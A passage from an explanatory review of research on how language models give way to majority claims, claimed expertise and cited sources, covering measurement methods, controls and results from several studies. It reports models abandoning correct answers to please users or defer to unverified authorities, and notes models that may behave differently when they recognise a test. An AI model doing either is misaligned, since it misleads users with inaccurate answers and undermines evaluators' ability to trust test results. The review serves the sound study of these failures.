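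Accuracy and robustness also diverge in published results. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave GPT-4o mathematics questions with a cue that a majority favoured a wrong answer. Its robustness rate was 63%, meaning that more than a third of its answers changed. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 56%, which on its own would suggest that the cue was harmless. Some of the answers would have changed even without a cue, because the temperature was 0.7.

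A reader can also check published figures against each other. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that changed, which is 100% minus the robustness rate. On one of the preference datasets in the same study, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points under the majority cue, but its robustness rate of 81% implies that only 19% of its answers changed. Either the two figures come from different sets of answers or one of them is wrong.

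### Separating the effect from noise

In the constructed example, 46 of the 200 answers changed, which gives a robustness rate of 77%. Suppose a second clean run, with no cue, gives the same answer as the first on 88% of the questions. Then 24 answers change without any cue, so sampling noise alone would produce about half as many changes as were seen with the cue. The 77% should therefore be compared with 88% rather than 100%.

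The flip rate has a noise floor as well. Because it covers only questions that the model got right the first time, some of them were lucky. If a model gets a question right in 70% of samples, then a repeat after a correct answer will be wrong 30% of the time, with or without a cue. Huang and Zhang therefore measure the effect of a line of text as the difference

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(r_i^{\text{cue}} - r_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

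where *r* is the share of samples in which the model leaves its first answer to question *i*, and the control is the same conversation without the line. On arithmetic problems with many steps, up to 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed in the control. In the constructed example, if 7 of the 140 right answers moved to the option named in the cue on the clean rerun, the flip rate above noise would be 21/140, or 15%.

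The accuracy drop needs a different check, since random changes should go in both directions about equally. McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for language models, uses only the questions that changed from right to wrong (28) or from wrong to right (8):

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(28 - 8)^2}{28 + 8} = \frac{400}{36} \approx 11.1$$

If the cue had no effect on accuracy, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and one as high as 11.1 about once in 1,200 tests. The exact version of the test treats each of the 36 changes as a coin toss, and the probability that at least 28 go the same way is about 0.0012. Noise is therefore very unlikely to explain the drop, although it may account for about half of all the changes.

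The pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 4 to 16 percentage points, compared with roughly 1 to 19 if the clean and cued runs are treated as two separate groups of 200 questions.

When each question has several samples, the researcher should calculate the share of right or cued answers for each question, then compare these shares. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. Treating 20 samples of one question as 20 separate questions exaggerates the evidence. Pooling the runs this way on Zhou's programming problems made the interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems.

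### Controls

McNemar's test can show that accuracy fell when the researcher added the sentence about a majority. It can't show that the majority was the reason, because any added sentence might have done the same. Controls change one part of the cue at a time. For the printer question, where the wrong cue was "Most people who answered this question chose (D)", they could look like this:

| Control | Prompt | Other explanation it tests |
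|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun | The clean prompt again | Answers vary between samples |
| Neutral note | "Most people who answered this question did so at home." | Any extra sentence of this length disrupts the answer |
| Answer without a source | "The answer is (D)." | The model follows an assertion, whoever makes it |
| Hedged cue | "A few people who answered this question may have chosen (D)." | Any mention of people choosing (D) is enough |
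| Moved cue | The original cue, placed before the question | The effect depends on the cue being the last thing in the prompt |

Hu and Qu ran several such controls on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered at temperature 0, received some added text, and answered again.

| Added text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral lines | 19.7% |
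| Six lines naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong answer, without a source | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models abandoned even more answers when the claim came from nobody in particular than when it came from six people, so most of the apparent "conformity" was a response to the repeated answer. Only the expert panel added to this effect, by about 13 points. Comparing the six people only with the request to double-check would make their social influence seem strong. These models are small, and a larger one may respond differently, but separating social influence from the effect of the repeated answer still requires the unattributed claim as a control.

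Neutral text is hard to write. Hu and Qu's six lines included "Please review the question carefully", which might itself prompt a model to reconsider. Even when the six lines without a source repeated the correct answer, models changed 25.7% of their correct answers, so persuasion by a wrong claim can't explain those changes.

A hedged cue, such as Kumar and Chopra's weakest wording, names the same answer as a stronger cue but gives it less backing. If the effect grows with the strength of the source, naming the answer can't be the only cause. They also checked part of their analysis with the cue both before the question and after the options. If an effect disappears when the cue moves a few lines, it reflects the layout of the prompt more than the influence of majorities or experts.

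### How a test goes wrong

A floor effect occurs when a measure has no room to fall. If a model gets only 14% of ten-option questions right, accuracy can drop by just 4 percentage points before it reaches the level of guessing, and 200 questions yield only 28 correct answers from which to calculate a flip rate. Clean accuracy near the guessing rate is the warning sign. A flip rate near zero similarly leaves little room to measure whether a remedy works. In one of Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B gave way to the cue in 4.7% of samples, so a remedy could have lowered that rate by at most 4.7 percentage points. On free-answer questions it gave way in 35.6%, which left much more room for improvement.

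Test awareness is harder to detect. A model that recognises an exam question, or a planted hint, may behave differently than it would with a real user. One sign is a chain of thought that mentions a test, though the lack of such a mention proves little. Another is a large gap in results between exam and conversational versions of the same question with the same cue. Huang and Zhang cite a 2026 study by Ivanov and Africa that replayed realistic conversations to reduce this problem and ranked models differently from earlier tests.

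Using one fixed wording is probably the fault that most undermines comparisons between models. Huang and Zhang tried nine follow-up lines on eleven models. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. Across the ten models in their main comparison, rankings from the two kinds of line were unrelated (an average correlation of -0.01). GPT-5-mini moved by 38 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer. It would therefore look like the most easily swayed of the models or fairly firm, depending on which of these two lines a test used.

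The instruction that tells a model how to format its answer can affect how often it gives in to an objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question and slightly changed its wording, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 8 points less often on the same 36 questions. Huang and Zhang found that pressure from the user shifted answers to yes/no questions towards "no", whichever way they phrased the question. The remedy for both problems is to write several versions of the prompt before seeing any results, run them all, and report the spread as well as the average.

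Unreadable answers can look like bias if the scoring program counts them as errors. An implausible score is often the first sign. Kübler and colleagues dropped a mathematics benchmark because Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on it before they had changed anything, which they attributed to a parsing mismatch. In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues added instructions against bias to the prompt, and Qwen3-4B then scored 40.9% on 246 clean two-option questions. Guessing would give about 50%, and chance is unlikely to explain a score that low on so many questions. Unreadable answers could explain it.

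Leaving out unreadable replies is better than counting them as wrong, but it can also distort the result if the cue makes them more common. Huang and Zhang therefore leave them out, then check whether the effect would keep its direction if they were all counted as right or all as wrong. For example, a model might get 140 of 200 questions right on clean prompts, then give 120 right answers, 68 wrong ones and 12 unreadable ones on cued prompts. Counting the 12 as wrong gives an accuracy drop of 10 percentage points, leaving them out gives about 6, and counting them as right gives 4.

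## Effects of majority claims

A majority cue can be a bare statistic, such as "90% of people chose B", or a list in which Participant 1, Participant 2 and several others each answer B. Both present B as the majority choice, but the list also repeats the letter, and Hu and Qu found that repetition alone can make small models abandon correct answers. A statistic gives the answer only once, so it is a better test of whether the majority claim itself has an effect. Researchers can also change only the number in the statistic, as Koo and colleagues did when they replaced 85% with 0%.

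When a prompt lists each participant's answer, researchers can add participants one at a time, have one of them disagree, or label them as people or AI systems. Such a list also resembles the input to a model in a multi-agent system, where several models work on the same task and receive one another's answers. The main studies of conformity in language models use lists, and their results may overstate the effect of a single sentence saying that 90% of people chose an answer.

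In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced a list of identical answers from earlier participants with one sentence in which the organiser of the exercise reported that they had all chosen B. The models then conformed much less, although the information was the same. The researchers tried this after finding that Llama-3-8B-Instruct put the most weight on the repeated letter in a prompt about neural networks. That finding comes from a single question, which is thin evidence for a mechanism, but the comparison between the list and the summary agrees with Hu and Qu's result.

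### Early tests with lists

Zhu and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families: Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. They used four question sets with answer keys, including the exam benchmark MMLU, and two sets of opinion questions. From the sets with answer keys, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own. The model then answered again after one to nine participants had all given the same wrong answer.

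Conformity grew with the number of participants, on both opinion and factual questions. It seemed to depend on the other participants agreeing with each other, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU hardly changed when they answered at random.

The models were also more likely to conform when they were unsure. Llama-3-8B-Instruct conformed more in the MMLU subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of -0.78 across the 57 subjects). All the models were initially less confident on the questions where they later conformed than on those where they never did.

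The participants' tone also affected their influence. Answers phrased as ordinary remarks ("I think it is Kings") had more influence than bare answers, and confident remarks had even more. Hesitant remarks had less influence than neutral ones on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but more on Mistral and Qwen2.

Weng and colleagues tested 11 models on BenchForm, their set of 3,299 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, under five protocols. One is the clean prompt, and two add a single round of six answers, either all wrong or all correct. The other two add a history of earlier questions. In the Trust protocol, the six other respondents answer five earlier questions correctly, then all give the same wrong answer to the test question. In the Doubt protocol, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the test question correctly. The model is not told which answers were right.

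The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly alone but wrongly under the protocol.

| Model | Wrong majority, no history | Trust: wrong majority with a good record | Doubt: correct majority with a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
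| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but a model that errs under the Doubt protocol has departed from the group. If it noticed that the six had been wrong five times in a row, distrusting their next answer was reasonable, although it could have relied on its own answer. The clean prompt contained no earlier questions, so the longer prompt may have caused some of the errors under both protocols with a history. The figures without a history are easier to interpret, but they run somewhat higher than a flip rate would because they count a change to any wrong answer.

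The condition with a correct majority and no history shows how selectively a model follows the group. Qwen2-7B switched to the right answer on 98.7% of the questions it had missed alone, but it also abandoned 95.3% of its right answers when the majority was wrong, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Llama 3.1 405B switched to the right answer on 29.0% of the questions it had missed and abandoned 10.0% of its right answers. It was probably less sure of the answers it had got wrong, which would make it more likely to change them.

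Weng and colleagues also reduced the number of participants who agreed while keeping the total number of other participants at six. When the majority shrank from six to three, Llama 3 70B's error rate under the Doubt protocol fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. Under the Trust protocol, however, Qwen2 72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse, but they had also changed the dissenter's record to show wrong answers in the earlier rounds, which, if anything, gave the model a reason to trust the majority.

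Asking the models why they changed their answers was not informative. When the answer had changed in the direction the protocol predicted, Llama 3 70B's responses acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 7 of 260. Some of Qwen2 72B's changes may have had other causes, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did.

### Twelve models and seven wrong peers

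Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, four each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line comparison, two sets of MMLU questions, two sets of school science questions, three sets of logic puzzles, and MMLU-Pro. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh prompt, followed by the answers of seven participants who had all chosen the same wrong letter. Each combination of model, task and condition had 100 such trials, run at temperature 0. The study's conformity rate is a flip rate.

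On average, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when the prompt told them to reason before answering. Both rates are well below the roughly one in three for Asch's students. Llama-3.2-3B raises the first average because it conformed in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without it, the average would be about 10.8%.

Some of this conformity is reasonable. Each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. The line comparison is trivial for people, but it was one of the hard tasks for small models because they had to compare rows of equals signs. Models with up to 4 billion parameters got only 48% right with three options. If such a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows 22% of the answers and guesses another 26% correctly. More than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and it makes sense to abandon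 a guess when seven others agree on something else.

The 13.3% also includes any effect of reading the same letter seven times. Soffer and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the letters the same and changes only who the seven participants are. It adds one sentence stating the model's group and a label after each participant's name stating that participant's group.

| Groups | Peers without labels | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
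|---|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Average with chain of thought | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The colours don't indicate who is likely to be right, yet they produced the largest difference of the three. Swapping them changed each rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. A majority labelled as human had almost the same effect as an unlabelled one, perhaps because models treat unlabelled participants in a study as human.

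The evidence is stronger for the gap between the two groups than for the rise under a majority from the model's own group. That rise averages 3.5 points (p = 0.023), and Soffer and colleagues didn't adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons. The rise is not significant when the groups are model families, largely because Llama-3.2-3B conformed less under every kind of label, including its own group's. Leaving that model out makes the rise significant for all three kinds of group, but excluding an outlier after seeing the results is a weak basis for a claim. The gap between the two groups averages 9.1 points and is highly significant with all 12 models included, and both sides of that comparison contain a sentence about group membership.

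Soffer and colleagues conclude that chain of thought removes most effects of group identity. With chain of thought, the average for each labelled group does not differ significantly from the average for unlabelled peers. However, a direct comparison of the two labelled groups still shows a gap of 2.4 points (p = 0.001), so reasoning made the effect much smaller but did not eliminate it.

Another experiment labelled participants as certified for safety or not certified. When the prompt did not label the model itself, the model followed a wrong majority labelled as certified in 19.6% of trials and one labelled as uncertified in 6.2%. A safety certificate is weak evidence that someone can solve a logic puzzle, though it sounds more relevant than a colour, and the model had no way to check it.

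### Why one ally rarely helps

In Asch's experiments, conformity fell sharply when one other participant gave the correct answer. When Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with one who answered correctly, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference well within chance. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters all conformed slightly less, but five smaller ones conformed more, with the largest increase (9.6 points) in Qwen2.5-7B.

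Further allies did help. The table gives conformity rates without chain of thought, averaged over eight of the nine tasks.

| Correct answers among the seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters (2 models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion (6 models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion and more (4 models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

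The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer when it lost its majority, while the larger ones responded to every additional ally. The larger models behaved roughly as if they were treating the peers' answers as evidence. Suppose there are two options and each peer is independently right 60% of the time. Seven peers who agree shift the odds towards their answer by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17. If one of the seven sides with the model instead, the factor is only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A model that was 90% sure of its own answer, with odds of 9 to 1, should therefore switch when all seven disagree with it but keep its answer when it has one ally. On this reasoning an ally can only reduce conformity, so the increase in some smaller models needs another explanation.

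The effect of an ally who gave the correct answer also depended on the ally's group. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group barely changed conformity (16.7% to 16.4%), while an ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%.

One possible explanation is that a label has more effect when the list includes both groups, because one participant from Group Green among six from Group Blue makes colour more noticeable than seven from Group Blue would. Another possibility is that models treat members of the other group as likely to be wrong, so their dissent counts in the majority's favour. Nothing in Soffer and colleagues' prompts justified such distrust of Group Green, whereas the dissenters in BenchForm's Trust protocol had a record that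 would have made it reasonable. With chain of thought, the average increase disappeared.

### Frontier models asked the same question many times

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six current commercial models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The models filled in the missing word in ten sentences styled after an American college entrance exam, a task meant to come as naturally to a language model as comparing lines does to a person. One sentence describes the "______ destruction of the rainforest", which went ahead despite protests. GPT-6 Luna most often filled the blank with "relentless".

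Each model first completed every sentence 100 times in its own words at temperature 1. Any word it wrote in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that fit the blank but the tested model had never written. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's favourite word, some partly similar and some quite different. The researchers used these words to make four-option multiple-choice questions, each with two words to be compared and two fillers.

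The model answered each question 100 times alone, then 100 times after each of four lists of participants' answers. The lists had one, two, five or ten participants, who all chose whichever of the two words the model had picked less often alone. The shift is the increase in how often the model picked that word. For example, a rise from 20 trials in 100 to 69 would be a shift of 49 percentage points.

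| The two words compared | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite and another preferred word | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| The favourite and a word close in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| The favourite and a partly similar word | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| The favourite and a word with a different meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

A single participant produced a shift of 22 points between two preferred words. Average shifts increased with the number of participants up to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten, much as conformity in Asch's groups levelled off after three opponents. With ten participants, the shift between preferred words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

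These effects are large, but most of them aren't errors. The sentences have no answer key, and if a model itself regularly writes both words, it can follow other people's preference between them without making an error. In the comparison closest to Asch's, where one word changes the meaning of the sentence, no model shifted by more than 2 points. The results are therefore compatible with very low flip rates on exam questions that these models can answer reliably, but ten sentences of one type can't establish this.

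Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare shifts between preferred words to informational influence, and shifts towards words the model had never written to normative influence. They say they don't mean that models feel social pressure. The terms don't fit well even as labels, because a close synonym that a model didn't think of is still a good answer, and a person might choose it without wanting to please the group. They also suggest that someone could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but their experiment tested only single steps.

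### Do several judges resist better than one?

Companies and researchers sometimes combine several LLM judges, hoping the group will be more reliable than any single judge. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes judgments more resistant to biasing cues. The judges compared 480 pairs of responses from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and 439 from a set with human preference labels. The majority cue was a bare statement that most people favoured one of the two responses, and every model in the group saw it. The researchers measured the robustness rate, which they call consistency.

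In one arrangement, a judge scored both responses, and a critic whose instructions encouraged disagreement replied. The judge could then revise its scores, and the exchange continued for three rounds. Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of four models on both datasets. In all 18 cases, robustness to the majority cue was lower after the first exchange than for the judge alone, by 0.7 to 9.7 percentage points (about 4 on average). When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, robustness fell from 74.6% to 66.7%, then rose to 70.4% by the third round.

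Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but the robustness rate counts every changed verdict, whatever the cause. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree probably makes verdicts less stable with or without a majority cue. Consistency also fell after the first exchange in their tests of other biases, such as the test that swapped the order of the responses. Attributing the drop to the majority cue would require rerunning each debate without it.

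In another setup, a separate model read the judges' verdicts and either picked one or wrote its own. With verdicts from four judges, this "meta-judge" was less robust to the majority cue than the same model judging alone in 9 of 12 comparisons. The differences were mostly small, ranging from 5.2 points worse to 3.1 points better. The meta-judge did better than debate but showed no sign of reducing the cue's effect. A group of judges corrects individual mistakes only if its members make different ones, and these judges had all read the same sentence about what most people preferred.

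### Why models follow a majority

Researchers have suggested that models conform to majority claims because they treat other answers as evidence, imitate patterns in their training text, or were rewarded during training for being agreeable.

Models treat others' answers as evidence, which explains much of when they conform. They conform more often on hard questions and when they are less confident. Randomly chosen answers hardly affect them, and six frontier models ignored even ten participants who chose a word with a clearly different meaning. Chain of thought may halve conformity because a model that has worked through a problem has less reason to rely on others' answers.

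Some results are hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence. Colour influenced answers to logic puzzles, although it is no evidence about them. A correct answer from an ally made the wrong one more attractive, and a list was more persuasive than a sentence with the same content. Surprisingly, hesitant participants also had more influence than neutral ones on Mistral and Qwen2.

Imitation can account for several of these exceptions. A model first learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, where something repeated six times is likely to appear a seventh time. Copying such repetition would explain why lists are more effective than summaries. It can't explain the effect of group labels, since the wrong letter appeared equally often whichever group the seven participants belonged to. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models also pick up social habits from text,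 which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. This fits the direction of the label effects, but almost any human-like behaviour could be explained the same way. The one prediction that is easy to check also fails, because people conform much less when they have an ally and the models mostly didn't.

Trained agreeableness is the least convincing main explanation for conformity. After learning from text, most chatbots go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them to follow requests and give replies that people like. If this were the main cause, tuned models should conform more than untuned versions, but Zhu and colleagues found that they conformed less in all four model families. They found the same pattern for agreement with a user. On trivia questions, the untuned Llama-3-8B adopted a user's wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 25%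 for the tuned version. Tuning might still add some agreeableness while reducing the tendency to copy by a larger amount, and current models may be trained differently from those of 2024.

Soffer and colleagues further object that training on human ratings rewards a model for pleasing the user, and the other participants in these tests are not the user. A model trained to please people should also follow human majorities most readily, but the models followed other AI systems more. The objection isn't decisive, because the participants' answers appeared in the user's message, and a model could take them as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Presenting the same answers as search tool output would test this. If conformity fell, agreeableness towards the user was probably part of the cause.

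## Effects of claims of expertise or authority

If models follow other people's answers mainly to please the user, the same wrong answer should influence them less when it comes from a source other than the user. Authority cues can test this because the claimed authority can be either the user's or an outside source's. The following are the common forms of these cues for the printer question, where (D) is again the wrong answer.

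| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Named expert | "A professor of mathematics thinks the answer is (D)." |
| Made-up citation | "According to a 2019 paper in a mathematics journal, the answer is (D)." |
| Verified-source note | "According to the verified source, the answer is (D)." |
| User who claims expertise | "I'm a mathematician and I'm pretty sure the answer is (D)." |

A model that switches to an answer because it is attributed to a professor, a journal or a verified source is deferring to that source, whereas a model that switches because the user claims to be a mathematician is agreeing with the user, which is sycophancy. Developers now train models against sycophancy, but a model that has learned to contradict its user may still accept whatever it reads in a document.

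Deference to authority can be hard to distinguish from agreement with the user. Many tests quote a professor's opinion in the user's message, and a model may infer that the user shares it. When users claim expertise themselves, they also state their own opinion, and the opinion seems to matter more. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion regardless of the expertise the user claimed. "I believe" led to considerably more agreement than "They believe".

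### Four levels of expertise

Expertise has a clearer effect when it is attributed to a third person. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open-weight models on algebra problems, law exams and two sets of medical exam questions. Each question had one version with nothing added and eight followed by a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. The suggested answer was correct in four of these eight versions and wrong in the other four. The medical ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. The ranks ran from high-school pupil to professor in mathematics, and from undergraduate law student to senior legal counsel in law.

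The table shows accuracy when the prompt includes a wrong cue, for one model per question set. All four models scored well above guessing on prompts without the cue.

| Questions | Model | Clean | Lowest rank | Second rank | Third rank | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA-RAT) | Phi-4-Reasoning | 36.2% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Law (LEXam) | Gemma 3 12B | 46.0% | 31.3% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 6.3% |
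| Medicine (MedMCQA) | Olmo 3.1 32B | 40.9% | 32.5% | 31.1% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 45.0% | 18.7% |

Accuracy mostly fell as the rank of the person giving a wrong answer rose, though not evenly. Gemma 3's accuracy fell more when the wrong answer came from a third-year law student than when it came from a law clerk. Wrong answers from medical students hardly affected DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but those from a physician lowered it by 36 percentage points. Its robustness rate fell from 80% with the first-year student to 39% with the physician. When the physician's answer was correct, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 92.4%.

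A physician's wrong answer also made the model more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On MedQA, a first-year student's wrong answer raised DeepSeek-R1's entropy by 0.131, while a physician's lowered it by 0.261. Someone who weighs a fallible expert's opinion against their own contrary view usually ends up less certain. In the earlier two-option example, a model that was 70% sure of A became only 63% sure of B after the source contradicted it. The drop in entropy therefore suggests that the physician's opinion largely replaced the model's own. However, the effect varied a lot. Gemma 2's entropy on the same questions fell by only 0.031.

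DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.6% on MedQA when a first-year student gave the right answer and 52.4% when the student gave a wrong one. At least four other models also did better when the student was wrong. They seem to have treated the student's choice as evidence against that option, which makes sense only if first-year students do worse than guessing. This is a clearer sign of bias than following a physician, who may well be right more often than a model that scores 54%.

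Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others and that the algebra problems were the most affected. Neither conclusion is well supported. They read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. On the algebra problems, clean accuracy ranged from 18.1% to 36.2%, while guessing among five options, the number in the printed example, would give 20%. Models that are mostly guessing will change their answers easily in any subject.

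*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) reports the same ordering of medical ranks in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. When the prompt included a wrong answer attributed to a physician, accuracy on MedQA fell to 15% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Qwen3 and 34% for Gemma 2. The paper describes these as scores on questions that the models had answered correctly without a cue, but compares them with a no-cue accuracy of about 60%, so it is unclear which questions the figures cover.

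*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed identical answers to human experts, friends or other language models. Attribution to experts changed the tested models' answers most, both towards correct answers and away from them. When friends and another model disagreed, the tested models tended to switch to the other model's answer. This fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that models followed AI peers more readily than human peers with no stated expertise.

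### The same wrong answer from a source and from a user

Kumar and Chopra directly compared source deference with sycophancy in five open-weight models and three commercial ones. Each trivia prompt asked for an answer in one short sentence and listed two options, so a guess would be right half the time. The wrong option came from the same Wikipedia category as the right one. When asked which planet the moon Ophelia orbits, Qwen3.5 answered Uranus on the clean prompt and Saturn when the prompt included a note that the verified source gave Saturn.

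The table gives the share of wrong answers on clean prompts and the flip rate after one such note. The last column compares the note's effect with that of a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer. A value of 1 would mean both raised the share of wrong answers equally.

| Model | Wrong on the clean prompt | Flip rate with the source note | User's effect relative to the source's |
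|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% | similar |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% | 0.75 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% | user's claim had no harmful effect |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% | 0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

With the note added, seven of the eight models switched away from between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. OLMo-3.1's rate is a poor measure of its knowledge, because the model got slightly fewer than half of the clean prompts right, and many of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Guessing is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, which answered more than 90% of the questions correctly without the note.

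Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly ever followed the note, giving wrong answers in just 2.8% of the readable replies when the note was present. However, the scoring program could read only 77% of its replies, compared with more than 90% for the other models, and the unreadable ones might include some changed answers. Kumar and Chopra treat Gemini as a real exception, which seems right, though they have no explanation for it.

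They also fitted a pattern of internal activity to neutral notes and added it to clean prompts, which flipped only 0% to 2.9% of answers. They report this as the effect of a neutral note, but it doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer after reading one. Comparing different wordings gives more useful evidence. Every note named the same wrong answer, but in all five open-weight models, a hedged note saying that one source suggested the answer caused the fewest flips, and a note citing a verified source caused the most. Gemma-4 was wrong about 13% of the time with the hedged note and 67% with the verified-source note, compared with 10% on the clean prompt.

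It is fairly clear that agreeableness toward the user doesn't explain why Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 followed the source note, because the user's claim had little effect on their answers. On 1,024 matched questions, the source note raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by 79.6 percentage points, while the user's claim raised it by 0.8. For GPT-5.4, the source note raised the share by 34.5 points and the user's claim lowered it by 3.1.

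However, the two cues differed in more than the speaker. The source was "verified" while the user was only "pretty sure", and the source's note came before the question while the user's claim came after it. The earlier position probably didn't make the source more influential, since *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that authority claims had more influence after the question than before it in all five models tested.

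Wording accounts for part of the gap. Kumar and Chopra also wrote prompts that first named the speaker, either the user or a verified expert source, and then quoted the same sentence. This reduced the gap between source and user from 86.5 to 50.0 points in GPT-OSS, from 58.8 to 34.0 in OLMo-3.1, and from 34.8 to 20.1 in Qwen3.5. The reduction was 42% in all three, which is surprisingly regular for models from different developers, so the result is worth replicating.

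Within the study, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer on 40% to 87% of prompts with a verified-source note, depending on the experiment. The experiments used different questions and different wording for the note, so the 45% to 88% range shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of these models.

### Finding and removing a direction

Behaviour alone can't show whether source deference and sycophancy depend on the same internal process, so Kumar and Chopra changed the models' internal activity while the models were answering. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers called an activation.

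To find a direction associated with source notes, the researchers averaged the activations from many prompts with a wrong source note and subtracted the average from the same prompts without it. They then scaled the result to a length of 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

With only two dimensions, suppose the average activation is (4, 6) with the note and (1, 2) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). To remove this direction from an activation *h*, the researchers subtracted the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

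$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

If *h* is (5, 5), then *h* · *v* is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. With *α* = 1, the new activation is (5, 5) - 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6), which has no component along *v*. With *α* = 0.5, it is (2.9, 2.2), which keeps half of the original component. Full removal does more than undo the note's effect, because even the average clean activation in this example has a component of 2.2 along *v*.

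Kumar and Chopra used the same method to fit a separate direction to the user's claims, then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of wrong answers.

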